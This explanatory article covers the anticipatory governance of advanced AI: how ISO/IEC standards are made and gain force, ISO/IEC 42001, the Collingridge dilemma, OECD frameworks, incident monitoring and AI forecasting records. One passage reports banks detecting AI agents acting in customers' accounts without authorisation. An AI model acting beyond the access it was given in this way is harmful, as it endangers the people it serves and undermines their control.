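# Anticipatory governance of advanced AI and globally representative standard-setting

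## What is a technical standard, and how does it come to bind AI developers?

Anticipatory governance means preparing rules and institutions for a technology while its effects are still uncertain and people can still change its course. Governments and researchers now apply the idea to advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the systems built on them, including agents that carry out tasks with little supervision. One tool is the technical standard. Standards already set the dimensions of shipping containers, for example, and several international organisations now write them for AI. A standard starts out as a voluntary document but can end up determining what a company may sell, so its authority depends partly on who took part in writing it.

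### Definition and organisations

A technical standard is usually defined as a "document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics "for common and repeated use". The definition comes from a vocabulary guide that ISO/IEC (2004) published and confirmed again in February 2026, and the wording quoted here is from Electropedia (2013), an online technical dictionary that draws on the guide. Consensus means general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without sustained opposition on important points. A note to the definition adds that standards should be based on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience. This condition is hard to meet for advanced AI because much of the science is still unsettled.

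Some scholars use "standard" more broadly, for any rule by which an expert body shapes products or practices. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a study by Roberts and Ziosi based on 50 interviews with AI standards experts, uses the narrow sense. This excludes guidance and test suites from industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum and MLCommons, and from government AI safety institutes, although these often work much like standards in practice.

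A standard also differs from a technical regulation in that compliance is voluntary, whereas an imported product that fails to meet a technical regulation may not be sold (World Trade Organization [WTO], 2017).

Six organisations matter most for AI standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers most industries, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical and electronic technology. Their members are national standards bodies, each representing its country. ISO and IEC run their information technology work through a joint committee, JTC 1. Its subcommittee on AI, SC 42, developed most of the international standards in this account. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for telecommunications, and its AI standards mostly concern the use of AI in networks. The IEEE, a professional association of engineers,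 has published a standard on bias in algorithmic systems and is preparing another on the evaluation of language models. CEN and CENELEC, two European bodies that work closely together, are writing standards to support the European Union's AI Act.

### From proposal to publication

Suppose Kenya's national standards body wants an international standard for reporting accidents that involve AI agents. It would follow the procedure in the joint Directives of ISO/IEC (2026). The latest edition is the first to give the two organisations a single set of rules.

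The Kenyan body submits a form justifying the work, along with a first draft or at least an outline, and nominates a project leader. Other committees and certain partner organisations may also make proposals, but an individual company has to persuade one of these bodies to propose the work. The committee's participating members, which are the countries that have committed to work and vote in it, then decide by ballot, normally over 12 weeks. Approval requires a two-thirds majority of those voting, and several of them must also promise to supply experts.

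A working group of experts writes the working draft. Countries nominate the experts, but each one acts in a personal capacity, so an engineer nominated by Kenya does not represent Kenya. The group revises the draft until its members reach consensus.

The text then becomes a committee draft, on which national bodies state their positions. The committee's secretariat, which one of these bodies provides, sends the draft to the participating members and to the observing members, which follow the work and may comment. Members have at least eight weeks to comment, and the committee must respond to every comment. The committee's chair normally judges whether consensus exists. A party that keeps objecting has a right to a hearing and may appeal, but it has no veto. The chair may skip this stage when the experts already agree.

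The central office in Geneva then sends the enquiry draft to every national body, including those with no seat on the committee, for a 12-week vote. National bodies are supposed to consult at home during this period. ISO describes them as opening the draft to the widest possible range of national stakeholders, whose comments form the basis of the country's vote. For a hospital or a trade union with no expert in the working group, this may be the first real chance to read the text. A country that votes against the draft must give technical reasons, or its vote does not count. This rule suits engineering disputes, but someone who thinks an AI draft is unjust has to recast the complaint as one about measurement, scope or procedure.

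If the draft passes and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. Otherwise, the committee revises it and the central office sends a final draft to all national bodies for a six-week vote. After that, nobody may alter its technical content, and the office publishes the standard. The office cancels any project that has not reached the final vote within 36 months, unless it grants an extension. If technical questions remain open, the committee can publish a technical specification, a more provisional document, while it works towards agreement.

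National bodies may adopt a published international standard as their own. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), for instance, is identical to ISO/IEC 42001.

### Compatibility and harm

A railway wagon made for one gauge cannot run on track of another, so every railway company has a reason of its own to settle on a common width. Roberts and Ziosi, who draw on the work of the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, call agreements of this sort interconnectivity standards. Industry writes them with little prompting, because compatible products reach more customers. AI has a few, among them a standard on cloud interoperability and the common licences under which open-source developers share models and data. Demand has been modest, though, since one company's model can usually do its job without connecting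 to another's. (Agents that have to work with each other's tools would create more.)

Most standards work on AI addresses externalities, the effects that one party's conduct has on others, such as pollution. This work includes standards on the safety, security and fairness of AI systems. A related group of standards deals with laws that have effects across borders. For example, a company in Brazil may have to satisfy European rules as well as Brazilian ones, and a standard that both regulators accept reduces the burden.

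The incentives are weaker for externality standards. For example, a developer that follows a standard for testing a model for bias against job applicants pays for the tests and may have to delay a release or accept lower accuracy. Much of the benefit goes to applicants, who are not its customers. A competitor that skips the tests saves the money, and its model runs just as well. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees gave these weak incentives as one reason why several advanced AI companies, including OpenAI, had largely stayed out of the formal standards bodies.

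Companies have some incentive to adopt externality standards, because they may want to protect their reputation or reassure buyers. Still, the interviewees described the adoption of international AI standards as low. This is an expert impression, since no public dataset records who follows which standard, but it fits the economics, because externality standards usually need outside pressure to be adopted.

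### How a voluntary document gains force

The most direct way to bind companies to a voluntary standard is to pass a law requiring them to follow it. Governments commonly do this, because it lets them use a standards body's technical expertise without writing the detail themselves. The EU's AI Act takes a softer approach. Companies may prove compliance by other means, but a company that follows a harmonised standard (a European standard written at the European Commission's request) is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Roberts and Ziosi regard such standards as mandatory in effect.

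Certification works through reputation. An outside auditor checks a company or product against the standard and issues a certificate, which customers can rely on when they cannot inspect it themselves. This works poorly for language models because developers update them so often that a certificate for a particular model may soon lose its value. Some of the experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed thought it better to certify the organisation instead.

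A contract can also make a standard binding. If a bank requires its AI supplier to hold a certificate, a supplier that loses the certificate breaches the contract, even if no law mentions the standard. DQS's *ISO 42001 explained* reports that customers and procurement departments increasingly ask AI providers for documented governance. DQS sells certification, so it has an interest in saying this, but the mechanism is well known from other industries, where a dominant retailer can impose a standard on its whole supply chain. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that it will work as strongly in AI, where a few developers sell general-purpose models to buyers in every sector and no single buyer has a dominant retailer's leverage.

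International trade law binds governments, which in turn regulate companies. The agreement on technical barriers to trade is part of the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*. Its Article 2.4 requires a member government that needs a technical regulation to use the relevant international standard, or the relevant parts of it, as a basis for that regulation if the standard exists or soon will. A similar duty covers testing and certification procedures.

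A standard that companies do not have to follow can still help defeat a binding law, as one did in a trade dispute over fish. A European regulation prevented Peruvian exporters from selling their product as "sardines". According to InforMEA, a database of environmental law, Peru challenged the regulation at the WTO in 2001, citing a standard from the Codex Alimentarius, the international food code. The standard lists the Peruvian species among those that may be sold under that name. Peru won the case.

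A government whose AI rules depart from an international standard could face the same kind of complaint, but it would have defences. Article 2.4 does not apply where the standard would be "an ineffective or inappropriate means" of achieving a legitimate objective, "for instance because of fundamental climatic or geographical factors or fundamental technological problems". These reasons are only examples, and legitimate objectives include national security and human health and safety. A government could plausibly argue that a standard about office procedures does too little to protect the public from a dangerous model. Roberts and Ziosi note that countries diverge in practice because these exceptions are broad. The agreement also concerns products, so a government could dispute whether it covers a model that customers reach only over the internet.

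Even so, the article gives ISO and IEC a strong reason to care about their procedures. A WTO committee has set out six principles for judging whether a standard counts as international, and the two organisations say they designed their Directives to safeguard these principles. They include openness and the "development dimension", which concerns the obstacles developing countries face in taking part.

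### The example of ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023 and describe it as the world's first AI management system standard (ISO/IEC, 2023). A management system is the set of policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to pursue its objectives. Any organisation that provides or uses AI can use the standard, from a model developer to a clinic with a diagnostic tool. Roberts and Ziosi name Anthropic and the Indian technology company Infosys as early users.

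An organisation that adopts the standard must first decide which of its activities the management system will cover. Its top management then sets an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. Staff draw up criteria for which risks are acceptable, assess the risks of their AI systems against those criteria, and choose measures to treat them. They must also assess how each system could affect individuals and societies, including through foreseeable misuse. The organisation conducts internal audits and management reviews at planned intervals. When something goes wrong, it must deal with the consequences and consider the cause.

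An annex lists 38 controls. They include a channel for reporting concerns, records of where training data came from, and event logs kept while a system is in use. The organisation may leave some out or design its own, provided it records its reasons in a statement of applicability.

A certificate therefore shows that an outside auditor examined the activities within the declared scope and found a working system of this kind. This has some value because a company with such a system has named people responsible for its AI, and it must repeat its risk assessment when it plans a significant change. These practices can continue from one version of a model to the next.

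The certificate gives very little information about how a model behaves. The standard sets no maximum error rate, no limit on bias and no list of requests that a model must refuse. Its control on testing requires the organisation to define its own measures and criteria for using them. Two developers could hold the same certificate even if one tolerates a failure in every hundred answers and the other a failure in every ten thousand, because each wrote its own risk criteria and had its own managers accept the remaining risk. The declared scope may also leave out the product that a customer cares about.

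Roberts and Ziosi see this generality as part of a reasonable division of labour, in which standards bodies can settle how a company should organise an evaluation while faster-moving groups such as MLCommons supply the tests. A buyer who wants to know how often a model gives dangerous advice needs the results of such tests, but ISO/IEC 42001 largely lets the developer decide who sees them.

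## What does anticipatory governance mean?

### The Collingridge dilemma

Anticipatory governance is an answer to a problem that the scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it fairly easily, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his conclusion that by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

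Both halves of the dilemma have the same cause. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that a technology's effects become evident only after people have built it into products, used them widely and fitted them into the economy and social life. This process also makes the technology expensive to change. Suppose a developer is about to release an AI agent that can make payments from a customer's bank account. Adding a step in which the customer approves each payment would cost little. Two years later, shops may have redesigned their checkouts around the agent and banks may have rewritten their fraud rules. A regulator who has evidence of harm and wants the approval step must persuade all of them to change.

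Collingridge thought some control was still possible, and Genus and Stirling review his remedies, which they think later writers have neglected. He favoured technologies whose errors people can find and correct, and he wanted decision-makers to keep several technical options open so that they never depended on one. He also recommended designs that tolerate error and ways of making experts less dogmatic. On this view, many small units leave more options than a few very large ones that rely on specialised and expensive infrastructure. Advanced AI fits this advice poorly, since a handful of companies train the leading models in enormous data centres. None of these remedies requires anyone to foresee a technology's effects, because each reduces the harm from a wrong guess.

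### Foresight, engagement and integration

The term "anticipatory governance" gained its present meaning in research on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. In 2003 the US Congress passed a law calling for research on the social effects of nanotechnology and for regular public input. The National Science Foundation then funded a Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University. *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Guston, 2010) describes the centre's work and defines anticipatory governance as a society-wide capacity to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible".

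Guston uses "anticipation" in the sense of its Latin roots, which mean taking something into possession beforehand, and connects it with "capacity". He rejects the everyday sense of expecting something. Anticipatory governance is roughly like the work of a fire brigade, which trains for fires in kitchens, warehouses and tunnels without predicting which building will burn.

*Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology* (Barben, Fisher and colleagues, 2008) divided this capacity into foresight, engagement and integration. Foresight means describing several plausible futures and discussing them. For example, the centre held a workshop with a laboratory developing a table-top device to detect disease from blood, urine or saliva before symptoms appear. Guston reports that the researchers changed the focus of their work as a result.

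Engagement means involving the public, ideally with information flowing both ways. In spring 2008 the centre organised a National Citizens' Technology Forum, where lay people at six locations across the United States deliberated about nanotechnology and human enhancement. Guston took it as proof that ordinary citizens can reach discerning judgments about an emerging technology, though he acknowledged concerns about the online sessions and the demands on participants.

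Integration means that social scientists and natural scientists work together. One project trained ten doctoral students to collaborate with scientists and engineers in twenty laboratory studies across North America, Western Europe and East Asia. The studies typically changed laboratory practice and made the scientists more aware of the choices they were making.

The three activities depend on each other. Citizens need descriptions of possible futures to deliberate about, and a social scientist who wants to bring public values into a laboratory must first find out what those values are. Guston calls the combination "ensemble-ization". It matters in practice because a government that pays for foresight alone will get reports that nobody has a reason to use.

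Anticipatory governance differs from the precautionary principle, which in its usual form holds that a government may restrict a technology that threatens serious harm before science has proved the harm. The principle is a rule for how to decide when evidence is missing, whereas anticipatory governance leaves that decision open. Guston places his approach between "doing" and "banning". He illustrates the first with the slogan of the 1933 Chicago World's Fair, "Science finds, genius invents, industry applies, man adapts". For the second, Guston (2011), in a set of lecture slides titled *Anticipatory Governance*, cites the moratoriums proposed by the campaign groups ETC Group and Friends of the Earth. Licences, liability rules, treaties, testing, codes of conduct, public protest and technical standards fall between the two. A moratorium could still be right in a particular case. But even a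 government committed to precaution needs a way to learn which harms to guard against and when it can safely lift a restriction.

The evidence from Arizona is encouraging but thin, since most of it comes from the centre's reports on its own projects. Guston acknowledged that the methods needed refinement. The centre had demonstrated a citizens' forum, but he did not know who would run one that directly influenced policy. He also said the work needed large and lasting funding. The centre had asked for $13 million and received $6.2 million, so it dropped two of its four planned research themes. Guston added that scientists, officials and the public would have to change their attitudes, and that someone would have to find the incentives and political coalitions to make this happen.

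### The OECD's five elements

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which mostly high-income countries compare and coordinate their policies, turned the idea into advice for governments in its *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024). The OECD's science ministers welcomed the framework in April of that year. It has no legal force, and it covers AI along with other technologies, such as synthetic biology and quantum technologies. It has five elements, each with a list of actions. The following account illustrates them with an invented case in which a government expects people to start applying for public benefits through AI agents.

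Under "guiding values", governments should put values at the centre of innovation policy. They start with the values that liberal democracies share, which is awkward for standards meant for the whole world, and then work out more specific values for the technology. This requires forums where different communities can deliberate, help for people who would struggle to take part, and reliable information. The values should then shape research agendas, the design of the technology and its regulation. In the benefits case, a general commitment to fairness might become a specific commitment that no claimant loses a payment through an agent's mistake without a human review. The government would then write that commitment into its research grants, purchasing contracts and regulations.

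The OECD uses "strategic intelligence" to mean usable knowledge about how a technology may develop and what effects it may have. Officials first scan for weak signals, such as a small company offering to fill in benefit forms automatically. They then use six assessment factors to judge how much concern the technology deserves and whether it is time to intervene. If it is, they assess the risks, uncertainties and possible futures in more depth, with more experts and members of the public. The OECD also wants governments to fund foresight and technology assessment, exchange methods with other countries and coordinate the work across agencies. These actions assume permanent staff who monitor technologies before problems arise, so a ministry that only commissions one report after a scandal would fall well short.

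The same six factors help a government decide how many stakeholders to involve and how deeply. It should choose methods that suit its purpose, which may be to build people's capacity, to communicate and consult, or to create something jointly. Policy makers, scientists and citizens should design technology strategies together. The OECD also recommends interdisciplinary research and "collaborative platforms" with industry, start-ups and civil society, and warns that vocal vested interests may dominate. In the benefits case, the companies selling the agents will take part without much encouragement, but claimants may need travel money, plain-language documents and an invitation before the ministry chooses a supplier.

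Agile regulation means reviewing rules in repeated cycles, responding to public concerns and coordinating regulators whose responsibilities overlap. The OECD lists actions such as testbeds and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out a product under supervision. It also says governments should consider outcome-based rules, which set a required result and let companies choose how to achieve it. For instance, a rule might cap the share of eligible claimants whom an agent wrongly tells not to apply. The OECD thinks such rules can work better where evidence is limited, although regulators must still be able to measure the outcome. The OECD also includes technical standards, principles and codes of conduct under agile regulation, as non-binding approaches that complement public governance. The last action is to involve private companies early and give them incentives to innovate responsibly.

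Governments should co-operate internationally because technologies cross the borders that limit most regulators' powers. For example, a benefits agency in one country may depend on a model trained in another. Governments should talk in inclusive multilateral forums before a crisis, agree on what counts as evidence, co-operate in science and develop international norms, including technical standards. Agreement on evidence matters because two regulators who accept different tests of the same model cannot easily recognise each other's approvals.

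The OECD's framework includes much of Guston's scheme. Foresight appears as strategic intelligence, engagement appears under the same name, and integration is part of the action on interdisciplinary research. Regulation and international co-operation are now separate elements, as one would expect in advice to ministries. The OECD says it wants governance to stimulate innovation as well as manage risk. How the elements apply depends on a technology's stage of development and the concerns it raises, so each government has to decide how to balance them when they conflict. For example, wide engagement takes months, but agile regulation may require a decision within weeks.

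### Applying the elements to AI

*Steering AI's Future*, an OECD paper (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), matches each of the five elements to existing work on AI. For strategic intelligence, it describes a database of AI incidents and an expert group on possible futures. For international co-operation, it lists efforts by bodies including the United Nations, the African Union and the G7. It gives more detail on engagement, which it divides into three levels.

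Informative engagement gives people accurate and timely information. For example, the OECD runs an online AI policy observatory with data, a blog and a LinkedIn community of more than 30,000 members. In consultative engagement, an organisation asks for views but usually keeps the final decision. The OECD has consulted the public in this way on its scheme for classifying AI systems and on how to measure a country's computing capacity. Collaborative engagement goes furthest, because participants are supposed to work out solutions together and share the decisions.

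The OECD's own examples of the third level show how hard it is to reach. One is its Working Party on AI Governance, whose members are mainly national officials nominated by their governments, though other groups also take part. Another is a network of more than 400 experts from government, business, universities, trade unions and civil society, which advises the working party. Giving advice falls short of sharing in the decision. Another example is the Global Partnership on AI, which joined forces with the OECD in July 2024 and contributes a community of experts. Anyone judging an organisation's claim to be collaborative should therefore ask who can block or change the outcome.

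Perset and colleagues also set conditions to meet before consulting citizens. Citizens must be able to influence the decision, leaders must be committed to considering what they say, and there must be enough money and time. A health ministry that invited comments on a diagnostic system after signing the contract would not meet the first condition.

The paper's discussion of agile governance covers sandboxes, standards and responsible business conduct. Sandboxes typically last about six months and waive certain legal provisions for companies while the regulator learns whether the rules need to change. Norway's data protection authority opened one for AI in 2020. The drawbacks of sandboxes include regulators' lack of technical expertise and the limited number of places for companies.

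Responsible business conduct means that companies look for harms in their own operations and those of their business partners, and act to prevent them. The OECD's experience with gold suggests that such a norm can spread when several marketplaces apply commercial pressure together. Trading bodies and exchanges in London, Dubai, Istanbul and India all require traders to show that they follow the OECD's standards. Investors can also apply pressure. In 2023, Norway's sovereign wealth fund announced that it would ask AI companies in its portfolio to show accountability and risk management in line with OECD principles.

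### The place of standards

Perset and colleagues call standards and "by-design" approaches essential to agile, cross-border governance. By-design approaches build privacy, security or transparency into a system from the outset. Standards give companies and regulators consistent norms, which makes compliance easier to demonstrate and check. Perset and colleagues also argue that writing standards and guidelines early in a technology's development can lead to stronger regulation later, once its effects are clearer. If so, early standards partly resolve the Collingridge dilemma by creating shared terms and habits before anyone knows enough to legislate. They could also lock in a poor design, so the benefit depends on the standards body's willingness to revise its work.

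An earlier OECD comparison found that the leading frameworks for managing AI risk follow roughly the same process. An organisation defines the scope, assesses the risks, treats them and governs the whole process. Most of the differences between the frameworks concern the last step. ISO/IEC 42001 also deals with process.

Perset and colleagues warn that compliance with some standards depends on metrics for qualities such as explainability, privacy and safety, which may not exist or which experts may not agree on. A committee can require developers to evaluate safety much more easily than it can define a test whose results are comparable across models. Perset and colleagues also note that a growing number of incompatible standards raises the cost of compliance, and that certificates issued under different standards need to be compatible.

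### The OECD AI Principles

The values in the 2025 paper come from the OECD AI Principles, which 42 countries adopted in 2019 and the OECD updated in May 2024. The OECD describes the principles as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The standard is a set of non-binding political commitments, not the work of a technical committee.

Five of the ten OECD AI principles concern values: inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The other five are recommendations to governments on research, infrastructure, policy, skills and international co-operation. The principles' most concrete success may be the OECD's definition of an AI system and its lifecycle. According to Perset and colleagues, the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States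 and the United Nations all use it in their rules or guidance. A shared definition settles what a rule covers, but governments that use it can still regulate very differently.

Under the recommendation on international co-operation, governments should promote global technical standards for AI that are multi-stakeholder and consensus-driven, so that AI is interoperable and trustworthy. The OECD uses very similar wording in its 2024 framework and adds that such standards help create markets for responsible products and services.

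In this phrase, "multi-stakeholder" means that governments and companies should not write the standards alone. ISO and IEC already work by consensus. "Global" suggests a standard that countries outside the OECD can use and, on a fuller reading, one that they help to write. However, the clause is addressed to governments, and the leading standards bodies have their own procedures. In ISO, for instance, a trade union's influence depends heavily on whether its national body consults it or nominates its expert. A government could sincerely support the principle without ever asking its national body who took part.

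### Speculation and present harms

In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann made the best-known objection to this way of thinking about the future. He criticised a pattern of reasoning he found in debates about nanotechnology and human enhancement, in which "an imagined future overwhelms the present". A writer begins with the possibility that, if engineers could connect brains directly to machines, somebody might use the connection to read people's thoughts. The writer then concludes that society must deal with this threat to privacy now, treating a conjecture as a fact that demands a response.

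Nordmann resisted this for several reasons. He argued that foresight that depends on credulity does not deserve to be taken seriously, and that some questions about radically altered human beings are unintelligible. Ethical concern is also scarce, so directing it at incredible futures leaves less for developments already under way. He did not object to every statement about the future. He contrasted his examples with the warning that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if global warming continues, which leads people to ask about the present: whether the trend is real and whether they can stop it.

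Supporters of anticipatory governance can reply that they do not rely on a single future, but this reply is only partly successful. Guston's centre produced several scenarios for discussion, and nanotechnology researchers checked its written scenes for technical errors. However, the centre's first set of scenes and its citizens' forum were both about human enhancement, the subject of Nordmann's complaint, and a scene can pass a technical check and still be wildly unlikely. Guston conceded that researchers had not worked out the concept of plausibility well enough.

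Another reply is that a sufficiently severe outcome justifies preparation even when it is improbable, just as people insure their houses against fire. This is reasonable, but it requires at least a rough estimate of the probability, because otherwise any imagined disaster could justify spending the whole budget if it were severe enough.

In 2007, Nordmann's examples of the "if and then" reasoning he objected to included the claim that growing machine agency would require changes to the criminal law. Companies now sell AI agents, and who is responsible for what they do has become a practical question. But a legislator who had drafted detailed rules in 2007 would have known almost nothing about the systems that eventually arrived. Nordmann's argument is therefore best read as a demand for evidence about present trends, not as a reason to avoid a subject altogether.

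Some measures also avoid the competition for attention between present and future problems. If a hospital must report failures of its diagnostic AI, the reports help today's patients and give regulators early warning about the next generation of systems. Perset and colleagues pair incident monitoring with foresight in roughly this way. Nordmann's point about scarce concern still applies to work that serves only a distant scenario.

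### Engagement and acceptance

Critics also suspect, with some reason, that organisers use engagement to win acceptance for decisions they have already made. *Foresight Study on the Risk Governance of New Technologies* (Read, Kass and colleagues, 2014) begins its case for better oversight of nanotechnology with the need to "facilitate responsible innovation and public acceptance". It is reasonable to hope for acceptance, but an organiser who treats it as the goal will tend to see opposition as a failure of communication.

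Genus and Stirling describe how public engagement is often marginal, while officials and companies make the key commitments elsewhere, frequently earlier. By deciding whom to invite and what to ask, organisers can reinforce choices that participants might have wanted to question. Citizens might discuss how to introduce a technology safely without anyone asking whether a different one would meet the need better. In the benefits case, claimants might have preferred a shorter form to an AI agent.

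Guston shared the worry, and wrote that engagement had to become less instrumental and more communicative. The OECD responds by recommending that organisers involve people from agenda-setting onwards and consult them only where they can influence the result. The expert group described by Perset and colleagues also included limits or bans on certain "red line" uses among its priority policy options, so refusal is at least an option. These are good conditions, but an organisation that ignores them faces no penalty. A useful check is whether the organiser said in advance what could change and later published what had changed.

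### Activity and results

A simpler criticism of the 2025 paper is that it is mostly a catalogue of the OECD's own work. Perset and colleagues acknowledge that they map existing initiatives by the OECD and related bodies and draw primarily on the OECD's experience. They report how many people follow the observatory and how many experts belong to the network, but not whether a consultation changed a policy or whether a government that used the tools dealt with a problem sooner than one that did not.

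In the paper's defence, its stated purpose was to illustrate how the elements apply, and many of the efforts it describes were new. The OECD has also continued to use the framework. Its web page *Anticipatory governance of emerging technologies* lists a toolkit for neurotechnology and another for health technologies, developed with the World Health Organization. Its *Anticipatory governance for responsible innovation in synthetic biology* (2026) reviewed national policies against the five elements and found that implementation "remains uneven". This finding is evidence of how far governments have adopted the approach, but a government can adopt all five elements without preventing any harm.

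It would be difficult for anyone to prove that anticipatory governance works. When early action prevents an accident, there is no accident to count, and researchers cannot observe how the same country would have fared without its foresight unit. Smaller effects are easier to trace. The Arizona projects recorded changes in what laboratories did. An evaluator could do something similar for AI by tracking one warning from a foresight exercise and checking whether any ministry, company or standards committee changed a rule because of it.

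## How far can governments foresee the course of advanced AI?

The record of horizon scanning, scenarios and forecasts suggests that governments can predict the direction of AI much better than its speed. These tools deal with what may come next, while incident monitoring records harm that has already happened and capability tests measure what today's models can do. A ministry that wants to act early on AI needs some idea of what is coming, but even an imprecise one can help. For example, a warning that AI agents will soon be handling people's bank accounts is useful even if nobody knows exactly when.

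### Counting incidents in the news

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, or AIM, searches the world's news for harm involving AI. An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as an injury, a violation of rights or the disruption of critical infrastructure. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor works. A commercial news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards AI events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then do the same for the individual articles, and the event gets the most common label. Another model writes a summary, adds details such as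 the country and the type of harm, and checks whether the event is already in the database. About 1,000 AI events enter this process each day. The OECD's page gives two figures for the number of incidents and hazards that result, about 10 and about 30.

By late October 2026 the monitor held about 18,600 entries. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference talk on the system, reported that incidents were rising in number but stable as a share of all AI-related events. Much of the increase may therefore come from growing news coverage of AI. The stable share does not show whether AI is getting safer or more dangerous to use, because it is measured against news events rather than how often people use AI.

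Some entries from October 2026 show why the monitor's totals should be read with caution. It lists a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could displace up to 9% of American workers as a hazard, so its data on risk include a prediction. It lists Ukrainian drone strikes on Russian data centres as an AI incident, although the AI systems suffered the damage rather than causing it. It lists the discovery of serious flaws in the programming language PHP twice, as a hazard and as an incident. The OECD labels the monitor a beta version and does not vouch for the accuracy of the news it collects.

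Reliance on the press is a deeper problem, and Perset and colleagues concede that it most likely makes the information incomplete. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares the route into a public database to a funnel. An incident gets through only if somebody recognises the harm as an AI failure and someone who will report it hears about it. A shocking answer from an American chatbot gets through easily. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country may never get through, because no single victim can afford to pursue it and no journalist hears of it.

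Another database, AIAAIC, shows the same skew. According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), 46.9% of AIAAIC's incidents came from the United States and 6.5% from the United Kingdom, the next country on the list. Some of this gap probably reflects heavier use of AI in the United States, but the database alone doesn't show how much. Slow harms also tend to go unrecorded. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that a child's growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces an event that anyone could report.

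The OECD plans to add court rulings, regulators' decisions and reports submitted by the public to AIM. Until then, AIM is better at revealing kinds of harm than at measuring how common they are. One well-documented report can alert a regulator in Nairobi to a new type of fraud, but a lack of reports from Kenya is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong there.

### Weak signals and scenarios

Horizon scanning is the search for weak signals and for unlikely events that would have large effects. AIM can also be used for this. One of its October 2026 entries reports that large American banks had detected AI agents acting in customers' accounts without authorisation and were restricting them. The entry names no customer who lost money, so a regulator could still treat it as an early warning. But scanning turns up many such signs every day and cannot show by itself which of them will matter.

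The OECD's expert group on AI futures has tried to identify the important possibilities. It began in July 2023 with 54 experts from at least 21 countries (OECD, 2023) and had more than 65 experts a year later. Its co-chairs are the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi of IBM and Michael Schönstein of the German Federal Chancellery.

An OECD meeting summary (2024) describes the group's method. OECD staff and members drew up 131 items: 21 possible benefits, 43 risks and 67 solutions. Members scored each item from 0 to 10 for importance, which combined the size of the effect with its probability. They also scored "actionability", or how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve over the next 10 to 20 years if the political will existed. Staff calculated how much each item's scores varied to show where members disagreed. Items that scored high on both scales counted as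 policy opportunities, while those that were important but hard to act on needed "heightened attention".

The OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* narrowed its final lists of 21 benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options to ten priorities each. The benefits include faster scientific progress and better healthcare. The risks include more sophisticated cyberattacks, the concentration of power in a few companies or countries, and competitive races that lead to too little investment in safety. The policy options include clearer liability rules, disclosure of key information about some AI systems, and retraining for workers.

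The staff also used the early scores to write scenarios. They took items that scored in the top fifth for importance and the top half for actionability, and turned them into contrasting outcomes. For example, the benefits of AI are widely distributed in one scenario and go to a select few in another. Members would then work out which policies led towards the better outcome. One member later suggested adding "mediocre futures", in which a few capabilities advance dramatically but old faults, such as the fabrication of facts, remain. That scenario could be very useful to a benefits agency, which would have to decide what to do with an agent that fills in forms extremely well but occasionally invents a claimant's income.

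The exercise gave governments a reasonable agenda but no dates, so nobody can later check whether its lists were right. Its importance score combined the size of an outcome with its probability, so a remote catastrophe and a likely nuisance could receive the same number. Some members thought people gave higher scores to familiar subjects, and others said the survey had neglected the speed of change. The OECD responded with plans for a separate forecasting exercise that would compare experts with "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction who need not know much about AI.

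### The record of forecasts

Researchers can check forecasts against outcomes in a way they cannot check scenarios. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects including AI, climate change and nuclear war to put probabilities on future events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the outcomes of the first 38 questions to be settled. Four concerned AI performance: scores on tests of mathematics (MATH), academic knowledge (MMLU) and the comprehension of long texts (QuALITY), and the date of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

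| What happened | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold-level result in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. The four results all depend on the same general progress in language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than four separate ones. The participants also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it turned out to be, so they were not cautious about technology in general.

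Two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend, did at least as well as the individual forecasters across the 38 questions. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably but still did not beat the extended trend. A ministry could reasonably start from the trend line and ask its experts what might change it. It would have less reason to rely on forecasters' records when choosing whom to believe about catastrophic risks, because the institute found almost no correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their views on those risks.

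### A trend that outgrew its test

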